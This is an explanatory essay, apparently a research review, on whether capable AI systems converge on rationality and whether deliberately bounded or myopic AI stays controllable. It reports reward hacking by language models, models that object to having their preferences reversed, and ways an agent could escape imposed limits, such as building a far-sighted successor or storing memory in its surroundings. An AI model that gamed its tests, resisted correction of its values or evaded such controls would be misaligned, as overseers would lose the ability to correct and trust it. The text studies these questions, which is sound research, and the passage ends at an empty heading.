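Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender. By design, seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Adding the outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it, while below 60% they changed their users less.

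These small simulations support the first premise, because the learners' behaviour depended on the training procedure as well as the score. They also count against relying on a trained limitation to last, because a change in the training procedure produced far-sighted behaviour that nobody had asked for and no learner had reasoned its way to. The result for the better recommenders suggests that capability may matter too, though it comes from only one artificial setting.

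In the same year, other researchers introduced performative prediction, a general theory of models that change their own data. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a central result about repeatedly retraining a model on the data its previous version produced. Under certain conditions, the model settles at a point where retraining no longer changes it, but this may not be the point with the lowest error once its effect on the data is counted. In the number-guessing test, for example, retraining always leads back to predictions of zero and an error of 2, although an error of 1.25 is possible. More recent papers, including *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) and *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), study how user feedback can cause such effects in language models.

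### Reward as a cause rather than a goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making actions that earned reward more likely in future. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the reward that shaped an agent need not be what the agent is trying to get, and that many people confuse the two when they expect a very capable agent trained this way to want reward.

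Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so the presses don't strengthen a desire for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press buttons and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

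Turner also argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans don't generally aim to do so. On this view, an agent ends up with whatever dispositions accompanied reward in training, which need not be consistent with each other.

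Turner limited his claim to a particular family of training methods and noted that he had not analysed language models. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions an objection from the writer gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimize for reward. By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test answers directly into the code. Turner argued in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that finding an unintended way to pass a test is different from wanting reward for its own sake. He cited an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

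He also conceded that a language model already has the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. One commenter thought that recent models did want to solve the task as the scoring defined it, at least when programming. The commenter thought the evidence counted against pure reward seekers but suggested that training might make sufficiently capable AIs seek, at least in part, whatever gets them selected.

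### Pressures that training itself creates

A trait that doesn't hurt an agent's score in one environment may lower it substantially across many. Suppose the fire-watching AI trains in a thousand buildings, where the penalty for a missed fire ranges from 1 point to 100, and its designers tell it the penalty in each. A fixed threshold of 1/101 would lose points in most buildings. The best policy is to estimate the probability of fire accurately and calculate the threshold from the penalties. Training could then remove the bias without the AI examining itself. Turner makes the related point that broad training reinforces a way of thinking more widely if it helps in every task than if it helps in only one.

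But varied training removes only the inconsistencies that some task penalizes. If the designers always gave the AI accurate costs during training, it may still accept any figure a stranger gives it. Krueger thinks the more general argument, that rational agents are fitter, is fairly weak because physical limits on communication and computation complicate matters in the real world. He adds that humans seem highly irrational.

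Hard tasks may also favour programs that pursue goals. A network could solve ten mazes by memorizing ten routes. For ten million mazes, a short search procedure would take much less memory than memorizing every route, and it would also work on new mazes. If training produced such a procedure, the network would contain an inner optimizer. Krueger thinks this account is broadly correct and counts it among the main technical reasons to worry about advanced AI.

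But an inner optimizer can search well and still be irrational in other ways. It might overestimate the probability of fire and search for the best response to that estimate, or it might never plan more than a week ahead. Byrnes also observes that carrying out a fixed behaviour probably takes less computation than pursuing a goal, so he can imagine a goal-directed system that builds some of its parts to follow simple rules.

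Developers have reasons to want goal-directed agents. One commenter on Krueger's post argued that building an agent to pursue a goal, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, is generally the best way to achieve it, and doubted that everyone could agree never to build one. Another commenter pointed out that even if image classifiers never became goal-directed, somebody would eventually apply the same technology to reinforcement learning. If they are right, someone will eventually train AIs to have goals, even if AIs trained without goals never develop them.

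This makes goal-directed AI more likely, but developers may not select for rationality in every respect. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, and argue that developers can foresee many of the effects of their choices and may select for traits such as docility, even in a ruthless market. By the same reasoning, developers will probably remove a bias that customers complain about, but may keep one that customers like or never notice. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous, because they would compete in a truly Darwinian way.

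### Whether training supplies the wish to self-correct

According to the fourth premise, the wish to correct oneself is a separate disposition. A defender of Omohundro can reply that it doesn't have to be trained separately, because any agent that plans for results already has a reason to correct itself. Training would then only need to produce a planner that has the relevant knowledge about itself. But it might produce a planner that never applies its skill to itself, like a programmer who finds faults in other people's code but never questions their own habits.

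What such an agent does when it examines itself also depends on its motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that different motives can produce very similar behaviour in training but radically different behaviour later. One possibility it describes is a kludge, a patchwork of aims that happened to score well in training.

Suppose three fire-watching AIs behaved identically in training, and the owners then install sprinklers and tell all three about the new costs.

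- An AI that wants to minimize losses and estimates probabilities accurately raises its threshold immediately.
- An AI that wants to minimize losses but has inflated beliefs still sounds too many alarms. If it checks its record, it will find that the fires it rated at 67% happened only 2% of the time, and it will have its own reason to correct its estimates.
- An AI that came to value sounding the alarm at the faintest sign of smoke, for its own sake, understands the new costs perfectly well and carries on as before.

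The counterargument gives good reason to expect irrational traits in newly trained systems and to doubt that greater capability will automatically remove them, but it doesn't show that a capable agent will keep them once it can examine and change itself. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that an account based on selection in training leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AIs want. Of the three fire-watching AIs, only the one that values alarms for their own sake would keep its trait after learning all the facts. Philosophers who disagree about Parfit's man would also disagree about whether that AI is irrational.

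## What language models show about rationality and scale

The three fire-watching AIs are hypothetical, but researchers have run related tests on real systems, mostly large language models. These models first learn to predict text (pretraining) and then learn to follow instructions from a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). They come in many sizes, so researchers can check whether stronger models are more rational than weaker ones, as Krueger's convergent rationality thesis predicts.

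Comparing models of different sizes doesn't explain why their rationality differs. Omohundro expected agents to look for their own flaws and remove them, but a larger model might have fewer flaws simply because it learned more in training, without examining itself.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function can represent what language models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 23 models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) to choose between pairs of these, answering only "A" or "B".

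A model may answer the same question differently on different tries. The researchers therefore asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the two options, and recorded how often each one won. They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies. In their formula, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

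P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a goldfish has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A model with many circular preferences would fit badly, whatever utilities the researchers tried.

The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Circular preferences also became rarer with size. If the choice in every pair were random, a quarter of all triples would be circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

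Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at its expected utility. The trend held when the question didn't state the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning.

A utility function can fit an agent's choices even if the agent has no such function inside it, so the researchers also examined the models' internal activity. They trained simple readouts, called linear probes, to predict each outcome's utility from that activity, and the probes were more accurate for larger models. The activity therefore contains information about utility, although a probe alone can't establish that the model uses it to choose.

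The models' behaviour matched their fitted utilities less closely. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and compared the answers with those utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time.

### What a good fit can miss

Averaging over the order of the options can hide an inconsistency. If a model chooses the parrot 95% of the time when it is option A and 55% of the time when it is option B, the recorded figure is 75%. A model that always chose option A would be scored as indifferent between all 500 outcomes. However, larger models gave more decisive answers across variations of the same question, which suggests they were less sensitive to the order.

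But order is only one feature of a question's wording. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) cites earlier studies in which language models changed their answers when irrelevant details changed. For instance, a model might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. Even if a utility function fits a model's choices among one set of descriptions very well, the model may rank the same outcomes differently when their descriptions change.

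Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about circular preferences, because the models had to answer "A" or "B". The models may have picked between options they had never ranked, like Jane, the electrician, when the interviewer made her choose.

A model's choices can also conflict with its stated principles. From many pairwise choices, the researchers inferred that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny any such preference when asked directly. A utility function could fit the model's choices perfectly without revealing that they contradict what it says about them.

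One result suggests that larger models are less consistent in how they value delayed rewards. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of one to sixty months. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. Across the models tested, hyperbolic curves fitted better as model size increased, and exponential curves fitted worse. The hyperbolic discounter in the earlier example reversed its plans merely because time passed, which an exponential discounter never does.

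This doesn't quite establish that the larger models would reverse their plans. The $1,000 was always available immediately, so the models never had to choose between two future dates. The researchers also left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve. Still, anyone who cites the rarity of circular preferences as evidence of growing rationality should also consider the trend towards the kind of discounting that Omohundro's argument predicts an agent would want to correct.

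### Random errors on long tasks

A model can have consistent preferences and still act inconsistently when it tries to do something difficult. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving the same task to the same model many times, usually at least thirty. They split the model's error into squared bias and variance, as in the delivery forecasts, except that the variance here is between repeated attempts by one trained model. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

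error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a journey takes 56 minutes and three models estimate its length repeatedly.

| Model's answers, in minutes | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0% |
| 50 or 62, equally often | 0 | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| 47 or 59, equally often | 9 | 36 | 45 | 80% |

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model improves. If a small model has a squared bias of 80 and a variance of 20, its incoherence is 20%. A larger model with a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15 has lower variance and only a fifth of the total error, but its incoherence is 75%.

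Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results. For software, they recorded which automatic tests the repaired code passed.

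The clearest result was that, in every setting, the models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so difficulty alone might have explained the result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

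On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, although the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at a similar rate for all questions, but variance fell much more slowly on hard ones.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function, so they knew exactly what goal the networks were learning to pursue. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over a long series of steps.

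A survey found a similar pattern. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This may have more to do with how people judge coherence than with intelligence, since a company does many more things than an ant and so has many more opportunities to look inconsistent.

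Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their tasks give only limited support for this, because nearly all of them had a known right answer and, they believed, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They acknowledge that with such a mismatch, bias could become the main source of error as models improve. In that case, a fire-watching AI that values alarms for their own sake would make very coherent errors.

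### Why both results can be right

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent, while Hägele and colleagues, who measured something different, found that they sometimes aren't.

A utility function can describe a model's usual choices even if its individual choices vary a great deal. Suppose a model picks a parrot over a cat, a cat over a goldfish, and a parrot over a goldfish, each 70% of the time. A utility function can correctly predict the more frequent choice for every pair. Yet if the model makes each choice once, its three answers form a cycle with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

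The largest models in *Utility Engineering* had far fewer circles than this, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. The length of the task matters too. Choosing between "A" and "B" takes one short answer, while repairing software may take dozens of actions, each depending on the earlier ones. If a model makes a random error on 1% of its steps and never notices, it completes one step correctly 99% of the time but a hundred steps in a row only 37% of the time. The studies are most comparable on short, easy questions, where they all found that larger models are more consistent.

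So a model may rank outcomes consistently but pursue them erratically, like a chess player who always wants to win but blunders more in long games. This fits a modest version of the convergent rationality thesis, in which more capable models have more orderly preferences and make fewer errors. It fits less well with the idea that greater capability removes every kind of irrationality at a similar rate.

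An agent can reduce its random errors by trying several times and averaging the results. Hägele and colleagues did this for o4-mini on science questions. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and bias stayed the same. If the squared bias were 10 and the variance 30, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance to 3 and the incoherence from 75% to about 23%. The agent can do this without rewriting itself, but ten attempts take ten times the computation, and it can't average attempts at something irreversible, such as sending a payment.

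### Which stage of training produces the biases

Averaging doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction, so it matters where those errors come from. Itzhak and colleagues asked whether language models acquire their cognitive biases in pretraining or in fine-tuning.

They scored each bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, one version asks what share of a budget to allocate. The other asks the same thing, but only after asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model allocates more in the second version, it gets a positive score, up to a maximum of 1. A score near zero means no systematic effect, and a negative score means the opposite effect. The researchers tested 32 biases, 30 of them with a thousand cases each.

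The main experiment used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose original fine-tuning had affected some biases in opposite ways. The certainty effect is the tendency to overvalue a sure thing, as in Allais's example. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises.

| Bias | OLMo before fine-tuning | OLMo after | T5 before fine-tuning | T5 after |
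|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The researchers then swapped the fine-tuning data, training OLMo on T5's examples and T5 on OLMo's. They repeated each combination of model and data with three random seeds, which determine chance features of training such as the order of the examples. The models resembled those with the same pretraining rather than those with the same fine-tuning data, which suggests that the fine-tuning data did not determine the biases. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones.

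A silhouette score across all 32 biases measures how much closer each model is to its own group than to the other. It runs from −1 to 1. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by fine-tuning data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, showed the same pattern.

The experiment supports the claim that pretraining matters more than the choice of fine-tuning data. But the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, so the two groups overlap considerably. OLMo and T5 also differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so the swap can't separate the two effects. And several of the biases hardly appeared until fine-tuning. OLMo's belief bias on invalid arguments, for example, rose from 0.00 to 0.53. To explain this, the researchers suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out.

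To save computation, the researchers used a fine-tuning method that adjusts only a small number of added parameters, and they cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. More extensive training might change the biases more. All four models are small by current standards, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and they suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, a larger model may have absorbed its orderly preferences from that text, as it did its biases, rather than working them out by examining itself.

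### Whether more reasoning removes a bias

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them correct a bias. Suppose a model would normally allocate 50% of a budget, but allocates 60% after a question that mentions 74%. Averaging a hundred of its answers would reduce random variation but leave the result near 60%. To correct the bias, the model would have to identify the 74% as irrelevant or work out what it would have answered without it. Longer reasoning gives it room to do this, but it could just as well use that room to justify a figure near 74%.

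The available results give no reason to think longer reasoning reliably helps. Hägele and colleagues found that telling models to reason more made them more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. That reduction was much smaller than the rise in incoherence when a model happened to reason longer than usual on a question. They didn't test framing or anchoring, so their results are about how steady the answers are, not whether reasoning corrects those biases.

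Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) compared immediate answers with reasoned ones more directly in an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. They had several OpenAI models repeatedly choose one of three levers, which gave 50, 100 and 150 points on average, with random variation. When the models could use their own judgement, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo did better if they had to answer at once than if they reasoned first. None of the models reliably settled on the best lever. The researchers had too little data for statistical tests, and these models are much older than those now trained specifically to reason, so the result shows only that reasoning can fail to help.

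### Models asked to reconsider their priorities

Critics of Omohundro argue that the wish to correct oneself is a separate disposition, which training may never produce. Lucassen and colleagues describe how training for long tasks might produce it.

Some researchers picture an agent's plan as a stack of aims, from the most general to the most specific. The top aim might be "help the user", followed by "solve this equation", "factor it" and "try 3 and 4". A competent agent must sometimes abandon one of the lower aims. They propose a test for when to do so, called counterfactual priority change. The agent should step back if replanning from some level, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next.

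If this test is applied without limits, it also covers an agent's most general aims. The habit that helps an agent abandon a bad method could also lead it to abandon a general aim that it would reject on examination. The researchers worry that a model might behave as its designers intended only because it has never examined its aims, and might stop behaving that way once it becomes better at planning.

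They tested the lower part of the stack with quadratic equations that couldn't be factored. They told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to try factoring first and switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. At intervals, they interrupted a copy of the model's working and asked whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes shortly before the point where it had actually switched, as one would expect if it stepped back roughly when the test recommends. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such rise.

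This reconsideration was limited, because the instructions had already mentioned the alternative method and nothing in the task gave GPT-4 a reason to question the goal of solving the equation. Different wordings of the question about changing approach also produced significantly different results, and the researchers had no principled way to choose among them.

Their other experiment came closer to testing self-correction. It used Dominion, a card game in which players build up a deck by acquiring cards. The researchers repeatedly drew six cards and asked each model which card in every possible pair it would rather have. When a model's preferences formed a circle like the fruit agent's, they showed it the circle and asked whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove it. Three of the six versions of this question asked about removing the circle and three about keeping it, so that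 a model inclined to say yes would not always appear to favour removal.

GPT-4 had far fewer circular preferences than GPT-3.5-turbo and, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, chose to remove them every time in all six versions. This is what Omohundro would expect of a more capable agent. A preference among Dominion cards is a means to winning, so circular preferences are a flaw by the model's own standard, at least while it is trying to win.

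However, GPT-4 only wrote that it would remove the circles. Nothing in the model changed, and it might have given the same circular answers if the researchers had started again with the same cards. It may also have learned from its training text that circular preferences are a mistake, and given the expected answer. The researchers found the circles for it, whereas an agent in Omohundro's argument has to find its own. Also, a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

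Mazeika and colleagues also measured how much a model valued hypothetical futures in which its preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strong preferences. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean present models actively resist changes to their values.

Together, these answers match the prediction that an agent will correct an inconsistency in its means but protect its ends. However, they come from different models, and both studies asked about hypothetical changes. They don't show that GPT-4 would act to remove its circular preferences, or that a model that objects to having its preferences reversed would act to prevent it.

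### Models that help to build their successors

To act on such answers, a model would need some way to change itself or its successor. Language models now do much of the work of building new models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measures of how much of this work AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

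Anthropic produced the figure itself by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. It rated the work on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

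Other companies' figures would be hard to compare with Anthropic's because there is no standard method of measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor such measurements.

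The figure measures how much of the work Claude does, whatever the purpose of that work, so even if it is exact, it is not evidence that models remove their own biases. If an engineer asks Claude to make the next model less prone to anchoring and Claude succeeds, the engineer has corrected the bias with Claude's help. Omohundro's agent would find the flaw and decide to fix it without being asked. This is close to Mint's description of AL5, where a system would identify a problem, work out what to do, and then develop, test and deploy the solution with no human involvement. Anthropic also says that a monitor checks every action by its research agents before they carry it out, so Claude could not freely rewrite its successor.

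The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months weakens the objection to Omohundro's argument that AI systems lack the skill to change their own design. It doesn't show whether they would use that skill to change their own irrational traits. The most direct evidence on that question is the Dominion experiment, in which a model was shown a flaw in its own preferences and asked what it wanted to do. The answers about reversed preferences help show which traits a model would protect. The results on utility functions, error-incoherence and cognitive biases describe models as training left them, and a model that had never examined itself could have produced all of these results.

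## Whether to build bounded rationality into AI systems or leave it out

An engineer who can make the next model less prone to anchoring can also leave the bias in place or add another. Some researchers have proposed deliberately building AI systems that plan badly, ignore the future, settle for less than the best option or leave some options unranked, because they expect such systems to be easier to control.

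### Restraint, economy and getting on with people

The main reason to limit an AI's rationality is that an agent searching for the best possible way to reach a goal may find one that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. An AI that searched less hard would be less likely to find a plan that caused one.

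Limits can also save computation, and people often find a program's decision easier to follow when it comes from a simple rule, such as counting the points for and against.

Some limits make a system more pleasant to deal with. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes video-game opponents that miss their first shot so that the player learns where the attack is coming from. It also mentions Google Duplex, a program that made an appointment by telephone and said "uh" to sound more human. But these systems only display a limit. The game opponent could hit the player but misses on purpose, which is rational if the aim is an enjoyable game.

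Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list four kinds of behaviour that depart from perfect rationality but can still give the best results: settling for a good enough option when resources are short, acting at random, passing up the highest known payoff, and copying human biases. A learning agent, for example, has to try some actions at random to find out which are good. An agent may also do better by passing up a high payoff if its opponent could act foolishly. Suppose one move earns 10 points if the opponent plays sensibly and loses 100 if it blunders, while another move earns 8 either way. If the opponent blunders one time in twenty, the first move earns an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 points, so the agent should choose the second.

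An expected utility maximizer that knew how often its opponent blundered would take the 8 points too. Cases like this are reasons to design an agent for the opponents it will actually meet, which doesn't require making it irrational. A designer might want the human biases for a different reason, which is their effect on people. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, people may trust a more human-like agent more, but an agent that imitates human error can also seem untrustworthy.

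### What a biased missile-defence system would get wrong

Omohundro asks readers to imagine designing Iron Dome, Israel's missile-defence system. Each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 apiece. The incoming rockets may cost only a few hundred dollars, and many would land harmlessly in a field. The control system therefore has to compare the expected harm from each rocket with the $100,000 cost of intercepting it.

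Suppose an interception works 90% of the time, and a rocket has a 1% chance of hitting a building and doing $5 million of damage. Intercepting it would save an average of 0.9 × 0.01 × $5 million = $45,000, so the system should let the rocket fall. If the chance of a hit were 10%, intercepting would save $450,000, and the system should fire. A system that exaggerated rare dangers by treating 1% as 10% would fire at both rockets and might run out of interceptors, while one that treated 10% as 1% would let the more dangerous rocket through.

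Omohundro concludes that designers of rocket-defence systems will want them to behave as rationally as possible, because lives are at stake. An enemy also has a reason to look for biases in the system. If the enemy learned that it exaggerated small dangers, they could use up its interceptors by firing rockets that cost almost nothing.

Competition has a similar effect in business. If one company's purchasing agent stops at the first acceptable price and another's searches for a better one, customers will tend to prefer the one that keeps looking, unless they value the restraint or the law requires it.

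Rational agents may also be easier to write rules for. In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman described AI research as an attempt to build *machina economicus*, a machine version of the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They suggested that AIs might fit that theory better than people do, so rules designed for rational agents would work better among AIs. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, but the seller can rely on such bids only if the bidders recognize that this is their best strategy.

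### Limits that designers cannot avoid

Every real system has limits. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that perfect rationality may be a futile goal, partly because no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will finish running. They think bounded optimality is the best framework, though often hard to achieve. A missile-defence system has to decide within seconds, so its designers must choose what to leave out of its calculations.

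On this view, designers only choose which limits a system will have. But limits that come from a lack of time differ from limits that designers add to restrain the system. A bounded-optimal program makes the most of its hardware, so a faster computer would make it more effective. A restraint should hold even when the hardware would let the system do more.

*Position Paper* (Minai, 2025) applies the idea of unavoidable bounds to safety. Minai separates the attributes that make an agent safe, such as obedience and honesty, from those that make it useful, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. He argues that even a robot waiter would need all the useful attributes, or it would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. But those attributes would also enable it to deceive and disobey, and years of learning could weaken the good behaviour it had when it left the factory.

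Minai concludes that designers can achieve at most "bounded alignment", which he models on bounded rationality. An agent has it if almost everyone it affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time, even if that behaviour isn't the best possible. He thinks people should expect no more of an AI than of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

His argument shows that a useful agent will be able to misbehave, not that it will. Human waiters could poison the soup but hardly ever do. His proposed standard also becomes less reassuring as a system handles more requests. If an AI behaves acceptably in 99.99% of interactions, a robot that serves 200 customers a day will misbehave about once every 50 days, but a system that answers 100 million requests a day will misbehave 10,000 times a day.

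Bounded alignment sets a standard for an agent's behaviour but doesn't specify how the agent should reason. Five other proposals limit how the agent reasons or what it wants.

### Human-like limits and biases

Trazzi and Yampolskiy call an AI artificially stupid at a task if its designers have deliberately limited it to match human ability. According to *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020), limiting AI in this way responds to the fear that a superintelligence might not share human values and might behave well only until it was strong enough to betray people.

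Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose restricting both an AI's hardware and its software. They suggest about ten million bits of storage, a figure they take from Alan Turing, and consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe because the machine could then store something like a copy of Wikipedia. The machine's working memory would hold two or three items. It would also take longer over harder choices, as people do, by following a psychological rule called Hick's law. Under this rule, going from 8 equally likely options to 64 adds as much time as going from 1 to 8.

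The storage limit would rule out most current AI, including small models that nobody considers superintelligent. OLMo-7B, one of the small models in the experiments on cognitive biases, has about seven billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each.

For the software, Trazzi and Yampolskiy list fourteen human biases that could make an AI safer. Each could also do something they don't want.

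| Bias | Hoped-for effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy (underestimating how long things take) | Plans to take over fail | Plans to build a hospital fail too, and the AI attempts things a careful planner would avoid |
| Confirmation bias | The AI keeps finding reasons to think that helping people is useful | It keeps finding reasons for any false belief it starts with |
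| Status quo bias | The AI prefers to leave things as they are | It does nothing in an emergency |
| Spotlight effect (overestimating how many people are watching) | The AI behaves the same with or without supervision | It hides its mistakes more carefully |

Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that some of these biases can lead to irrational behaviour and recommend caution in using them.

An AI with goals would have a reason to remove several of these limits. If its projects kept running late, it could check its record and correct its estimates. It could also rent more computing power if its own hardware were too limited. It might keep the status quo bias if it really preferred things to stay the same. Confirmation bias might remain because it could distort the AI's examination of itself.

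Trazzi and Yampolskiy would prevent such changes by forbidding the AI to rewrite its code, or by encrypting the code to make it harder to modify. They argue that an AI of human ability couldn't talk people into lifting the ban. This is optimistic, since ordinary people talk others into breaking rules every day. They admit that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult, and might even conflict with letting people correct the AI. The limits might also be too severe to allow general intelligence, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy say nobody could build a safe superintelligence from this design.

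In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger describes irrationality as one way to control what an AI can do. If it worked, people could build very intelligent systems and keep them safe by, for example, making them myopic. But he warns that such limits "might fail unexpectedly", even if the AI never changes its own code, because an agent can use its surroundings to make up for what it lacks. He recalls a program without memory that learned to store information in its environment. A commenter remembers a simulated robot that stored information in the position of its arms because researchers kept wiping its memory. Neither could find the original report, so these are only anecdotes. But people make up for limited working memory by writing shopping lists, and an AI with the same limit could do something similar.

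### Caring only about the present

A myopic agent has no reason to spend this year winning people's trust so that it can betray them next year. The same limit makes it less useful, because it won't spend today preparing for tomorrow unless someone rewards the preparation. An engineer could reward each day's work on a bridge by how well it served the finished bridge, but would then have to supply the foresight that the agent lacks.

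Whether the limit lasts depends partly on how short the agent's horizon is. Hobson's agent, which cares only about the next hour, has time to build a successor. Suppose the agent earns 1 point a minute and could spend ten minutes building a successor that earns 2 a minute. It would get 60 points by working the whole hour and 50 × 2 = 100 by building the successor first, so it builds the successor.

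The successor cares only about that first hour, but it doesn't have to switch itself off when the hour ends. Hobson imagined it aeons later, having taken over the universe, putting all its resources into time travel and into worrying that its clock was wrong. This is odd but consistent, because if nothing after the hour counts, the successor has no better use for its resources than pursuing remote possibilities, such as a one-in-a-billion chance that the hour isn't over.

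Krueger replied that a completely myopic agent, which optimizes only its current decision, probably shouldn't build successors at all, except incidentally. If the agent counts only the present minute, working is worth 1 point and building is worth nothing. But an agent whose present task is to write a program might write a far-sighted one because that scored best, without giving any weight to what the program did afterwards.

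A completely myopic agent therefore has no reason to remove or protect its myopia. Engineers could remove it by accident, for instance by adding an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

Hobson said he knew of no irrationality that would make an AI both safe and useful and would also survive self-modification. The two kinds of myopia illustrate the difficulty, because an agent with an hour to act has time to do something useful but also to build a successor.

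### Settling for enough

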